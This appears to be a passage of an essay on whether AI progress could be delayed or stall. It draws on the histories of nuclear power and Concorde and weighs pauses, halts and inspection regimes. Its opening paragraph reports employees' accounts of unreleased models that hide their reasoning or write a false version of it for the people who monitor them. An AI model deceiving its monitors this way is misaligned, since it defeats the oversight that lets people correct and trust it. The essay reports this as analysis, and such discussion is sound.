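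Companies might instead keep developing AI and keep the results to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources describe models that hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people who monitor them. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

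Internal use would delay AI's spread through the economy but not necessarily the research that produces better AI, so a later release could be more abrupt. A company that kept far more capable systems for itself would also gain power over its customers and competitors, and perhaps over governments, a kind of disruption that people worry about. Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

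### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

Nuclear power was one of two earlier technologies that stalled despite working machines, government money and confident forecasts. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the If Anyone Builds It supplement cites as fiction that was right in outline. Peacetime use of nuclear energy proved harder to predict. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, imagined electricity "too cheap to meter". By the early 1970s the commission expected the United States to have about a thousand reactors by 2000, but it had about a hundred that year.

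The forecasters' largest mistake was to assume that American electricity use would keep growing by about 7 percent a year, which would have meant a sixfold rise between 1973 and 2000. Growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, and use only about doubled by 2000, so utilities needed far fewer plants. Meanwhile, reactors were getting slower and more expensive to build as designs grew larger and regulators added requirements, and high interest rates made delays more expensive. American utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened public opposition, but orders had already collapsed.

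Critics had predicted some of this, especially the rising costs, but official forecasts mostly missed it. The stall was also not worldwide. France kept building reactors to a few standard designs, and by about 1990 nuclear power supplied three quarters of its electricity.

The problem with supersonic airliners was easier to predict. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a loud boom along its whole route, not only when it passes the speed of sound. In 1964 the US government tested whether the public would tolerate this with six months of booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute, was already warning that people would not accept the noise. Airlines still took options on more than 70 Concordes, the airliner that Britain and France were developing,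 and on 122 of a larger American design.

Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde was then useful mainly on ocean routes. It carried about 100 people and burned far more fuel per passenger than the Boeing 747, which had entered service in 1970. Then the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde, and together they flew fourteen until 2003. Few people foresaw the oil crisis, but anyone who followed the Oklahoma City tests knew about the noise twelve years before Concorde's first commercial flight.

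In 1965, someone extrapolating from the rising speed of airliners would have considered supersonic travel the default and been surprised if it didn't happen, whereas Lundberg would have been surprised if it did. How surprising an outcome is therefore depends on whether a forecaster considers only the trend or also what could stop it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Nuclear power competed with coal plants, and supersonic airliners competed with ordinary jets. Both alternatives were cheaper and did nearly the same job. AI competes mainly with human labor, which usually costs more than AI unless people have to check everything the AI does. A reactor design takes a decade to try out and correct, while AI companies replace their models every few months. These two cases were also chosen because they stalled, so they don't show how often promising technologies stall.

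A technology can stall in civilian use while its military use continues. Public opposition and high costs kept supersonic aircraft from most passengers, but air forces still fly them. The nuclear powers built tens of thousands of warheads while civilian nuclear programs struggled. Governments that fear falling behind will probably exempt military AI from any restrictions they place on commercial AI, so military AI could still bring rapid change.

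### How long a delay would have to last

There is now plenty of evidence that foreseeable obstacles could prevent rapid change. Chalmers listed most of these obstacles in 2010, and by the end of 2026 several were under way. One obstacle can also trigger another. The attack on Hugging Face led to a pause, and later incidents added to lawmakers' pressure to slow down. A worse accident could lead to both a much longer pause and a law. Even if each obstacle is unlikely to cause a long delay, the chance that at least one will may be considerable, so it makes little sense to call a long delay unexpected.

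Defenders of the claim can answer that the obstacles of 2026 delayed progress by weeks. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics five days after ending its second pause. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, over a period that included the forced withdrawal. To put off drastic change for decades, an interruption would have to bind every leading company and country, cover secret research and survive changes of government. No system does this now, and creating one, with inspectors in data centers and a worldwide register of advanced chips, would itself be a major change.

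This answer is right about deliberate halts, but it proves less than it seems to. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitor nuclear material in more than 180 countries, and most people never notice. Enforcing a halt with a similar system for AI chips would drastically change international politics, but it could leave ordinary work and institutions much as they are.

The answer also relies on the assumption that a lasting halt has to be deliberate. Nuclear power in the United States stalled for decades without a treaty or a national ban, mostly because utilities found reactors too expensive. Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater, even though nobody decided to give up on nuclear energy. AI could stall the same way if companies found that making it safe and checking its work cost more than the work was worth. The recent pace of spending and progress makes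 a stall unlikely soon, but disappointing returns could cause one without any surprising event.

How surprising an interruption would be depends mostly on its length. Another pause of a few weeks is nearly certain. A delay of several years, caused by a war, an investment crash or a ban after a serious accident, is a familiar risk that careful forecasters should include. A deliberate worldwide halt lasting decades would surprise most people, including many of the people campaigning for it.
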